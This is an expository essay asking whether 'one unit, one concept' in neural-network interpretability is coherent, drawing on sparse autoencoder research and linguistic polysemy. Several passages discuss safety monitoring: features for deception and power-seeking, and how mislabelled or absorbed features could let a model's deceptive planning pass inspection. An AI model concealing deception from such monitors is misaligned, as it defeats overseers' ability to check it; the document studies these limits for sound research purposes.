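# Is monosemanticity a coherent target given what linguistics knows about polysemy?

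## What the two fields mean by one meaning and many meanings

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained neural network computes internally. Researchers often divide the network into units, which are any parts that might carry meaning, and try to work out what each one stands for. A unit is monosemantic if it stands for one concept and polysemantic if it stands for several unrelated concepts. Since the early 2020s, many researchers have treated monosemantic units as the goal.

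Linguists have used nearly the same pair of terms for much longer. They call a word monosemous if it has one sense and polysemous if it has several related ones, and they have found it surprisingly hard to say how many senses an ordinary word has. Whether "one unit, one concept" is a coherent target depends partly on whether the same difficulty arises for networks.

### Neurons, features and superposition

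A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron outputs a single number, called its activation. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes new activations at every token, so the same word can produce different activations in different sentences. A layer's activations together form a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron.

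The worry about neurons came from image recognition. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to make pictures of what a neuron responds to by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the image to raise the neuron's activation. One picture can mislead, because a neuron may respond to several kinds of thing, so the researchers generated several at once and added a penalty for similarity between them. For one neuron this produced different sorts of ball, a fairly coherent category. For unit 55 in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, it produced cats, foxes and cars. The researchers concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units".

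Three years later Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, called this neuron polysemantic. They rejected the idea that it responds to some subtle look shared by cat faces and car fronts, because the generated images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common between them. Their glossary defines a polysemantic feature as one that responds to multiple unrelated latent variables, which are underlying facts about the input, such as the presence of a cat. A "pure" feature responds to only one latent variable. They wanted pure features because when a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them acts as 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They hoped it might be possible to "unfold" a network into pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

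The glossary also has the word "multifaceted", for features that respond to several different cases. Another neuron in the same network responds to dog heads whichever way they face, because it combines earlier neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads. Olah and colleagues count that neuron as a genuine dog-head detector with two facets, and the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture. This classification depends on the word "unrelated", which the glossary does not define.

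Training may produce such mixtures because they let a network use fewer neurons. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in one layer that detected only cars. In the next layer, the car signal was spread over a number of neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers called this superposition. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still distinguish them, so the network doesn't need a separate neuron for cars.

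*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the idea geometrically. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents something, and it need not line up with any single neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, since activating one looks like slightly activating others. In one experiment, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, it stored more than two, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

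Elhage and colleagues say they had trouble defining "feature". They considered three working definitions and wrote with one in mind, roughly that a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. They also thought it important not to settle on a definition too early.

Training can produce polysemantic neurons even without superposition, as a small calculation in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows. The example is a language model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of context, each followed by its own distinctive word. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts the next word perfectly in that context and gives equal probability to three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always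 gives equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions hidden among the neurons, researchers need a way to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of feature activations, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds *x* from that list, by adding up fixed directions in the proportions the list gives. Writing *f*ᵢ(*x*) for the activation of feature *i* and *d*ᵢ for its direction, the version that Bricken and colleagues used comes to this:

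$$\text{Encoder:}\quad f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+b_e\big)$$

$$\text{Decoder:}\quad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

$$\text{Loss, averaged over many } x\text{:}\quad \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

Training adjusts the weights *W*ₑ, the constants *b* and *b*ₑ, and the directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, which is small when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activation. The researcher chooses λ to set how much this penalty counts.

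Ideally, researchers would penalise the number of active features. But that number changes only in whole steps, which gives gradual training nothing to follow, so they penalise the total activation instead, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. They also explain why researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink all its activations and lengthen its directions to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the SAE any sparser.

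Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the layer they studied. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries (the full sets of features) of 512 to 131,072 entries, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. They describe the result as "a more monosemantic unit of analysis" than neurons.

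An SAE is trained to be accurate and sparse, and neither term of its loss measures meaning. People or other models have to judge afterwards whether its features stand for single concepts.

### Words with one sense and words with several

Falkum and Vicente's *Polysemy* gives the standard definitions for words. A monosemous word has only one meaning, a polysemous word has two or more related senses, and a homonymous form has two or more unrelated meanings. *Line* is polysemous, since people draw a line, read a line and wait in a line. *Coach*, which can mean a bus or a sports instructor, is a homonym, and linguists usually treat it as two words that share a form.

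A word can also be vague, meaning that it has a single sense that covers more than one kind of thing. *Aunt*, for example, can refer to a mother's sister or a father's sister, but it has one sense, which leaves the side of the family open. (Philosophers more often use "vague" for words without sharp boundaries, such as *tall*.) In practice it is hard to tell one general sense from two related ones, and linguists' tests for the difference do not always agree.

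The two fields use similar terms for different things. A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated things, but linguists call a word with unrelated meanings a case of homonymy. They use polysemy for a word with several related senses, which is closer to what Olah and colleagues called multifaceted. So the neuron for cats and cars resembles *coach* more than *line*, and a researcher who removes every such mixture of unrelated things still has the related senses to deal with.

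Four words will serve as test cases, running from the easiest to the hardest to divide.

*Bank* is the standard example of homonymy. Speakers today see no connection between the side of a river and the place that holds savings, although the two words go back to related Germanic roots. Even here there are arguably more than two meanings, since a savings bank is both an institution and a building.

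*Chicken* can mean the bird or its meat, and *rabbit* and *turkey* can also mean either an animal or its meat. Linguists call this regular polysemy, a pattern of related senses that several words share.

*Book* can mean a text or a physical object. Falkum and Vicente give the example "That book is boring. Put it on the top shelf." Here *book* refers to the text and *it* refers to the object, yet the two sentences sound natural together. Speakers can even describe both the text and the object with a single use of the noun, as in "the book is interesting but weighs two kilos". Linguists call this copredication.

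*Over* is the messiest example. A lamp hangs over a table, a dog jumps over a fence, a family lives over the border, and a concert is over. Each meaning is close to the one before it (above, above and across, on the far side, finished), but the first and last share almost nothing. This is called a meaning chain. Claudia Brugman, the linguist whose study of *over* started this line of work, identified nearly a hundred uses, as Falkum and Vicente report.

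### A word is an input, a unit is part of the machine

The polysemy of words does not imply that units are polysemantic, because words are inputs to the network and units are parts of the network that process them. A model could have one feature for riversides and another for financial institutions, activate whichever fits the sentence, and so represent the homonym *bank* entirely with monosemantic units. The same could hold for *chicken*, with one feature for the bird and one for the meat. Conversely, a polysemantic neuron could respond to two words that each have only one sense.

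Confusing the two also leads to mistakes in measurement. Suppose a neuron fires for *bank* in sentences about both lenders and riversides. The usual reading is that it represents two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that it may be responding to the word form, before the model has determined which meaning applies. Such a neuron would have one function, but whether it is monosemantic depends on whether "the word *bank*" counts as a concept.

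Linguistics is relevant here because saying that a unit has one meaning requires a way to count meanings, which the definitions in use mostly take for granted. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts, and they allow that some concepts in a network may have no human name. On their definition, a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and if interfering with those activations changes the model's behaviour on both. This careful definition includes a causal test but no rule for deciding when two concepts are distinct. It works well enough for the riverside and lender senses of "bank", but two people applying it in good faith could disagree about whether a chicken in the yard and chicken on a plate are one concept or two.

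Common ways of scoring SAEs don't settle the matter either. In one popular method, a language model writes an explanation of what a feature responds to, and the feature scores well if the explanation fits its activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that a feature for five unrelated concepts can score highly if the explanation lists all five. The score measures whether someone can describe the feature, not how many concepts the description contains.

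According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, researchers use at least five criteria for calling a unit monosemantic: the inputs that activate it belong together, it reliably detects one concept, a short description covers its behaviour, it does one causal job in the network, or it cannot be broken into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, a feature for *chicken* that covers both the bird and the meat has a one-word description but could still be split in two.

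### Word senses as sums of directions

Researchers applied this kind of decomposition to word senses before they applied it to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked with word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. Since *tie* gets a single vector, its uses for clothing, for drawn matches and for fastening all have to share it. They argued that the vector is approximately a weighted sum:

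$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\alpha_1 v_{\text{tie}_1}+\alpha_2 v_{\text{tie}_2}+\alpha_3 v_{\text{tie}_3}+\cdots$$

Under their model of how text arises, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense.

They tested this first on invented words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either with a new token, retrained, and compared the token's vector with the predicted sum. For a thousand such pairs and GloVe, a common type of embedding, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. These invented words are perfect homonyms, though, because each combines two unrelated words. For real polysemous words, they built sense vectors from the definitions and examples in WordNet, an electronic dictionary organised by sense, and measured how close each word's vector lay to the space those sense vectors span. The average cosine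 was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding, which is much closer than chance in 300 dimensions but a looser fit than for the invented words.

Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, the method from which SAEs developed, to recover senses without a dictionary. Sparse coding finds a set of directions such that every word's vector is close to a sum of a few of them. It differs from an SAE mainly in that it solves for each word's combination separately, whereas an SAE has an encoder that computes it in one step. They called the directions "atoms of discourse" and used about 2,000 of them, far more than the 300 dimensions of the space, so this was already superposition in the later sense. The nearest neighbours of the atoms for *tie* were words for clothing, league seasons, scorelines, electrical wiring and opera singing. The researchers attributed the opera atom to error. Seasons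 and scorelines might also be one sense of *tie* rather than two.

The researchers capped the number of atoms per word at five because allowing more mostly added noise. The total of 2,000 atoms has better support, because a large fraction of them came back when the researchers reran the procedure from different random starting points. Still, it is well short of the number of senses a dictionary distinguishes. In a final test, the method picked out the true senses of a word from a list of 20 candidates about as well as non-native speakers of English, with 65% of its choices correct and 75% of the true senses found. To reach these scores, Arora and colleagues had to compare each candidate with the word's own vector as well as its atoms, because the atoms alone were too coarse to represent WordNet's senses.

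## The case for one unit, one concept

When a language model gives a strange answer, a researcher can calculate how much each part of the network contributed to it. This calculation, called attribution, explains the answer only if the researcher can say what the parts stand for. The case for monosemantic units starts from this requirement.

### Why mixed units are a problem

Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Even if attribution correctly traces a prediction to that neuron, the researcher can't tell which of the four was involved.

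The fullest recent statement of this argument is *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, by Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang. They point out that the input words have the same problem. Their example is the textbook syllogism that infers Socrates' mortality from the premises that he is human and that every human is mortal. Attribution may pick out the word *Socrates*, but the model could have responded to that particular name, to names in general, to the subject of a premise or just to a capital letter. Zhang and Wang are less worried about image patches. A patch showing a dog's ear might matter for its shape, colour or texture, but these readings are few and closely related, so the ambiguity does less harm.

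The number of readings multiplies when units feed into one another. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them has 25 readings, and a path through four such neurons has 625. A circuit (a group of connected units that together carry out a computation) can contain many paths. If each unit had one meaning, each path would have one reading.

The safety argument is more ambitious. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, starts from the kind of claim safety researchers would like to make, such as that a model will never lie. Machine learning research normally measures average performance on familiar kinds of input, but this claim covers the worst case on inputs nobody has tried. Nobody can search through everything a network might compute, because even if the 512 neurons in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied could only be on or off, they would have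 about 10¹⁵⁴ possible patterns. But if the activations break down into components that people can understand one at a time, researchers can go through the list of components instead. Olah hopes that a complete set of features would provide "a hook to enumerate over", and so let researchers make claims about everything the model does.

The plan needs every entry on the list to be accurate. If a researcher labels a unit "cooking" but it also fires when the model is planning to deceive someone, the unit will pass inspection. The list also has to be complete, and its entries have to be safe both separately and in combination. It could run to millions or billions of entries, though Olah hopes that features come in families that make them easier to survey. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, but it explains why the goal is one concept per unit rather than units that are merely easier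 to describe than neurons.

### How the goal developed

The goal took its current form in papers that the AI company Anthropic published between 2022 and 2024. Elhage and colleagues began by describing an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout.

One approach is to build networks whose neurons each represent one concept. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes one attempt, in which researchers replaced the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. In blinded tests, a larger fraction of neurons then seemed to match a readily understandable concept, with little or no loss of performance. Bricken and colleagues later trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several things, as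 the researchers' one-neuron calculation would suggest. The team then abandoned architectural changes and used SAEs to decompose trained models.

They also say that in a good decomposition, people should be able to say when each feature is active and what it does to later layers, these two accounts should agree, and the features together should explain a significant part of what the layer does. Researchers could then monitor a feature, adjust it to change the model's behaviour, or show that the model used a certain property of the input in a particular case. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, although they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than an artefact of one model. So researchers can pursue the goal without believing that every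 network contains a ready-made list of concepts.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its three SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The researchers found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, transit infrastructure, deception, power-seeking and security vulnerabilities in code. This was much closer to the list that a safety check would need, but far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, and the researchers had no rigorous way to check whether the others captured what the model was computing. They also warned against reading too much into a feature for lying, since a model can represent lying without doing it.

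Researchers have since used such features to trace circuits, and some have gone back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's MLP neurons, the kind Bricken and colleagues had decomposed, are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they traced circuits through these neurons. This revises the earlier view that neurons are the wrong place to look, but the goal is much the same. Sparsity means that a few units are enough to account for a behaviour, and someone still has to work out what each unit stands for.

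### A set of concepts and a set of units

Zhang and Wang think the field has accumulated ways of scoring SAEs without first deciding what SAEs are for. They answer that the features should form an "atomic interpretable unit" basis, a set of basic parts to which a researcher can assign credit directly. A unit is atomic relative to an explanation if that explanation doesn't break it down further, even if someone could.

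The framework has two sets. C is the set of concepts that the researcher wants to explain, which may include objects, grammatical roles and patterns of reasoning. U is the set of units that receive the credit. In the ideal case each concept has one unit and each unit has one concept. Zhang and Wang express this through mappings between the sets. A mapping is injective if no two members of the first set go to the same member of the second, and surjective if it reaches every member of the second. Four of their five criteria follow from these properties:

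| Criterion | Requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | No two concepts share a unit | C → U is injective |
| Non-redundancy | No two units share a concept | U → C is injective |
| Completeness | Every concept has a unit | U → C is surjective |
| No dead units | Every unit has a concept | C → U is surjective |
| Per-input sparsity | Few units are active on any one input | Human limits |

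The fifth criterion exists because people have to read the explanations. Even if a dictionary matched concepts to units perfectly, a single sentence could activate a thousand units, and nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms.

If the SAE has fewer features than C has concepts, it must leave some concepts out or make some features cover several. If it has more, some features will be dead or will duplicate others. The researcher therefore needs to know roughly how many concepts there are before choosing how many features to train.

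### Testing the features that do the most work

Monosemanticity is a property of a single feature, so a score for a whole SAE has to combine many features. The usual practice is to count them all equally. Zhang and Wang object that a few features account for much of the activation, and that a mistake about one of those does more damage. They define the dominance of feature *i* on input *x* as its share of the total activation of all *m* features:

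$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}|f_j(x)|}$$

If three features are active on a token, with activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance, or share of the total activation, is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is its average dominance over many inputs. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. If all 4,096 features in a dictionary had contributed equally, those ten would have supplied about 0.25%.

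Zhang and Wang also object that the standard automated scores can reward a feature whose explanation misses some of its concepts, as well as one whose explanation lists five unrelated concepts. They imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up one token in ten thousand. A random test sample will probably contain neither, in which case a model predicting the feature's activity from an explanation that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score by answering "does not fire" every time.

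Their alternative, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), divides an SAE's features into four groups by mean dominance and samples 20 from each. For each feature, a language model reads the 20 passages that activate it most, without seeing the activation values, and explains the feature in one sentence of at most 15 words. The limit is meant to discourage lists of unrelated triggers. A judge model then receives the explanation and three new passages, with high, middling and low activation, and ranks them by activation. The feature's score is the proportion of these rankings that the judge gets exactly right, compared with one in six for guessing.

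Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs of seven types, trained on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. In the median SAE, the dominant quarter also had 1.64 times the average number of redundant partners, where two features count as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7.

The gap in DAME scores is small and appeared in only 65% of the SAEs. It was statistically significant for five of the seven types. On larger models, the dominant features scored lower in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B but in half or fewer of those for three Qwen3 models. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which language models do the explaining and judging. Across different combinations of two language models, tested on six SAEs, the average gap ranged from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

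Zhang and Wang also acknowledge that DAME doesn't count the concepts in a feature, so a good score is evidence of monosemanticity rather than proof. The word limit helps only partly, because the explanations averaged 23 words, which leaves room for a short list. Some low scores are also hard to interpret as mixtures. One dominant feature, which the model explained as detecting XML tags and their attributes, scored 0, while another, for commas that separate items in a list, scored 1. It isn't obvious that XML tags are less of a single concept than list commas. The result supports the narrower claim that short descriptions predict the activations of dominant features slightly less well, which is still a problem for attribution because it relies on those features most.

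### Dogs, breeds and the choice of C

Suppose that a unit fires on all dogs and on nothing else, and that poodles, greyhounds and beagles are the only breeds. Whether the unit is monosemantic depends on which concepts are in C:

| Concepts in C | One unit for all dogs | Three units, one per breed |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Passes | Redundant, since three units share a concept |
| Poodle, greyhound, beagle | Not monosemantic, since three concepts share a unit | Passes |
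| Dog, poodle, greyhound, beagle | Incomplete, since the breeds have no units | Incomplete, since "dog" has no unit |

The unit behaves identically in every row, and only the list changes. The question still has a definite answer in each row, so the definition is coherent once someone has fixed C.

Zhang and Wang sometimes describe monosemanticity more loosely, as features not mixing *unrelated* concepts. Breeds of dog are related, so the dog unit might pass on this wording even when C lists only breeds. The formal condition makes no exception for related concepts. This matters for a word like *chicken*, whose two senses are clearly related. A unit that covers both the bird and the meat fails the formal condition if C lists them separately.

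An experiment can fix C exactly. Zhang and Wang generated artificial activations from 128 known concepts, trained SAEs on them, and checked whether the same concept was present whenever a feature fired. The features averaged roughly 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the dominant ones scored slightly lower than the rest. A feature that fired only on poodles would score 1 for "dog" on this test, because it would never fire without a dog.

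The results were different when measured by correlation. The dominant features had an average correlation of 0.447 with their best-matching concept, against 0.273 for the others. Zhang and Wang explain that correlation ignores a feature's other associations and penalises it for missing cases, so a poodle feature would correlate only weakly with "dog". The dominant features correlated more strongly with "either of these two concepts", at 0.616, which suggests that many of them did mix concepts. Even with a complete list of concepts, researchers would therefore still have to decide whether a unit that covers part of a concept counts as standing for it.

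### Who fixes C?

Nobody has such a list for a real language model, and the choice tends to depend on which score researchers use. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, report no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity. One existing score for image models rates a feature as monosemantic if the images that activate it are similar according to a separate network, called an encoder. Filus and Pokuciński found that the scores changed with the encoder. CLIP gave the highest scores, apparently because it rates all images as fairly similar. Its average similarity between images was 0.52, compared with 0.07 for DINOv3, which gave the lowest scores.

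Filus and Pokuciński propose comparing images by which of the SAE's own features they activate. A feature for bird wings should score well because the images that activate it also tend to activate features for beaks and feathers. In one comparison, their score ranked a feature for islands and musical instruments above one for animals, textures, boats and food, while the encoder-based score ranked them in reverse. Their score's ranking seems more sensible. But their score also depends on how broad a concept is. Pictures of poodles probably have more features in common than pictures of dogs in general, so a poodle feature would tend to score higher than a dog feature, even if a researcher only wanted to know about dogs.

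The choice of C also affects which units count as redundant. Zhang and Wang found two features with similar directions, one firing on *they* and the other on *he* and *she*. These are two units for one concept if C contains "third-person pronoun", but if C distinguishes singular from plural, each concept has its own unit.

Defenders can reply that researchers only have to state how finely they divide concepts. Zhang and Wang include this requirement in their definition, which fixes concepts "at a stated explanatory granularity". A biologist can count the animals in a forest by species or by family, and neither count makes the other incoherent. Similarly, one researcher can say that an SAE is monosemantic with respect to dogs, cats and horses, and another can check that claim.

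This seems to answer the charge of incoherence. It also means that "this feature is monosemantic" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies which concepts count, and some choices of concepts are unsuitable for safety work. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of them. They present this as a strength, because the feature captures the general idea. But a monitor meant to catch a model writing unsafe code has to stop the code and allow the discussion, so it needs concepts narrow enough that no unit covers both.

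Stating the grain doesn't make an SAE learn features at that grain, however, because the training loss doesn't include C. The researcher finds out only after training whether the features match C. Where people can write down the concepts in advance, they can also train a detector for each one directly, and Zhang and Wang cite several studies in which such supervised methods outperformed SAEs. They also cite the defence that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. In that case the researcher can state a general level of detail beforehand but can't list the concepts.

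Zhang and Wang seem to want more than a stated level of granularity. They refer to the "appropriate" number of concepts for a layer, and say that researchers could in principle recover a real model's concepts if the SAE's size were close to the true number. A true number would have to come from the network rather than from the researcher's choice of concepts. Feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one feature into several, makes it doubtful that such a number exists.

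## The case that there is no natural list of single concepts

Olah's plan for checking a network's features one by one only works if the network has a definite set of features to check. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, say that this plan seems to presuppose a unique, objective way of dividing a network into features. Sceptics doubt that there is one. Part of their argument is conceptual and would apply to any method of finding features, while the rest depends on results from SAEs.

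### Directions, superposition and meaning

The conceptual argument first separates the superposition hypothesis from two claims that often appear with it. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent things as directions in activation space. The monosemanticity assumption is that each direction stands for something a person could understand on its own. A network could store all its variables as directions in superposition even if many of them meant nothing to a person looking at them one at a time.

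Good evidence shows that networks represent many things as directions, but a complete safety check would need them to represent everything relevant that way. A chess program that chooses a move by searching through thousands of continuations may not represent the reason for that move anywhere, in which case no list of its features would reveal it.

Sceptics also argue that people can split or merge apparently simple concepts at will. *Dog* could be one concept or a compound of breeds such as greyhound. Stating how finely to divide concepts, as Zhang and Wang require, settles this for the researcher, but it doesn't produce the network's own list of concepts. Sceptics can accept that some units are more monosemantic than others, and that a particular model might have a direction for dogs, but they doubt that the world is already divided into simple concepts for a model to copy.

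Training larger SAEs may not complete the list, because a larger SAE can learn combinations of concepts instead of single ones. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with separate directions for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. These six features are enough to describe all nine coloured shapes. An SAE with room for nine features may instead learn one for each combination, because a blue square then activates one feature rather than two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. At the limit, an SAE could have a separate feature for every activation vector in its training data. Such a list would have the same fault as the number system that a man with a perfect memory invents in a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Every number in it has its own unrelated name, which defeats the purpose of having a number system.

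Some of a network's variables may have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs to count the repetitions. If a network kept such a count, the passages on which the count was four might have nothing in common, and a researcher who interpreted the variable by reading those passages would probably dismiss it as noise.

A feature's meaning also depends on how the network uses it. In small language models, some features appear to carry information about whether a noun is singular or plural, which the model needs when a relative clause separates the noun from its verb. The passages that most strongly activate these features suggest narrower meanings. A label based on those passages could describe them accurately and still be wrong about what the feature contributes to the choice of verb form.

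These points don't all support the same conclusion. Calling nine features the wrong answer for coloured shapes assumes that six is the right answer, and so that this model has natural parts. The loop counter has one clear meaning to anyone who knows the program, so it is a problem for inferring meanings from inputs rather than for the idea of a single meaning. The argument about dogs denies that there is a natural list, but it is about human concepts. A network might still have its own natural division, and if it does, SAEs of different sizes should converge on it.

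### Splitting and absorption

SAEs of different sizes don't seem to find the same features. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters. In a larger SAE, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text, which is an example of feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a mild case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which had one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case *l* and another for those starting with a capital *L*. They don't consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to recognise and a researcher might want either one "starts with L" feature or two.

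Feature absorption is worse, because it leaves a general feature that fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Paulo and Belrose mention an SAE with one feature for "starts with L" and another for the token *lion*. Since *lion* starts with L, both features should be active on it, but switching one off can lower the training loss.

To see why, suppose that the two concepts have directions of length one at right angles to each other, and that the model's activation on *lion* is their sum. The SAE can rebuild this sum exactly in two ways:

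$$x = 1\cdot d_{\text{L}} + 1\cdot d_{\text{lion}} \qquad\text{(penalty } 2\lambda\text{)}$$

$$x = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{d_{\text{L}}+d_{\text{lion}}}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\text{(penalty about } 1.41\lambda\text{)}$$

In the second version, the *lion* feature has a new direction that already includes "starts with L", and the general feature doesn't activate. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower. The general feature still activates on *lamp* and *letter*, so it still looks like a detector for initial L, but it now detects words that start with L except *lion*. Training can also encourage absorption in TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features instead of penalising total activation, because absorption frees a place for another feature.

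Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on *short*, where a feature for that word fired instead. The *short* feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for initial S, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the *short* feature before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant.

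They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. This is a problem for monitoring, because a feature that seems to track deception could similarly fail to activate on some cases of it, and the passages that activate the feature most strongly would not show which cases it misses.

### Are the dictionaries complete, and are their features atomic?

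Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the idea of a natural list more directly. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. Their main experiments used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

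"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by SAE stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Adding a feature should reduce the error if it carries information the smaller SAE lacks, and increase the error if the smaller SAE already has that information, because it is then counted twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper uses cosine similarity as a guide and classes a feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

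Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel, meaning that the smallest SAE had nothing similar. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Most of the remaining features were variants of ones the smallest SAE already had, and the researchers had to swap these in rather than add them. Some resembled several of the smallest SAE's features at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined those features.

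This shows that the smaller SAE missed things, but it would also have missed things if GPT-2 had a natural list of 100,000 features. Reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, which fits either a very long list or an endless one.

Their test of atomicity is more relevant. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 feature directions from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents". The meta-SAE used about four meta-latents per feature on average. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for Android, the operating system, broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's meta-latents and asked it to pick the feature from five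 options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

These breakdowns account for 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the remainder. Absorption could also explain some of the parts. If the Einstein feature has absorbed "starts with E", a meta-SAE will find "starts with E" inside it, whether or not the model treats Einstein as a compound. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the features of large SAEs aren't atomic, but weaker evidence about the concepts in the model.

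### The same data with a different seed

A natural list should also be the same each time someone looks for it. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets their initial weights. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. For each kind of direction, they used an algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

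In SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Unshared features tended to be harder to interpret, but some had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature matched to it in the other SAE was almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's features as a useful decomposition rather than a universal list.

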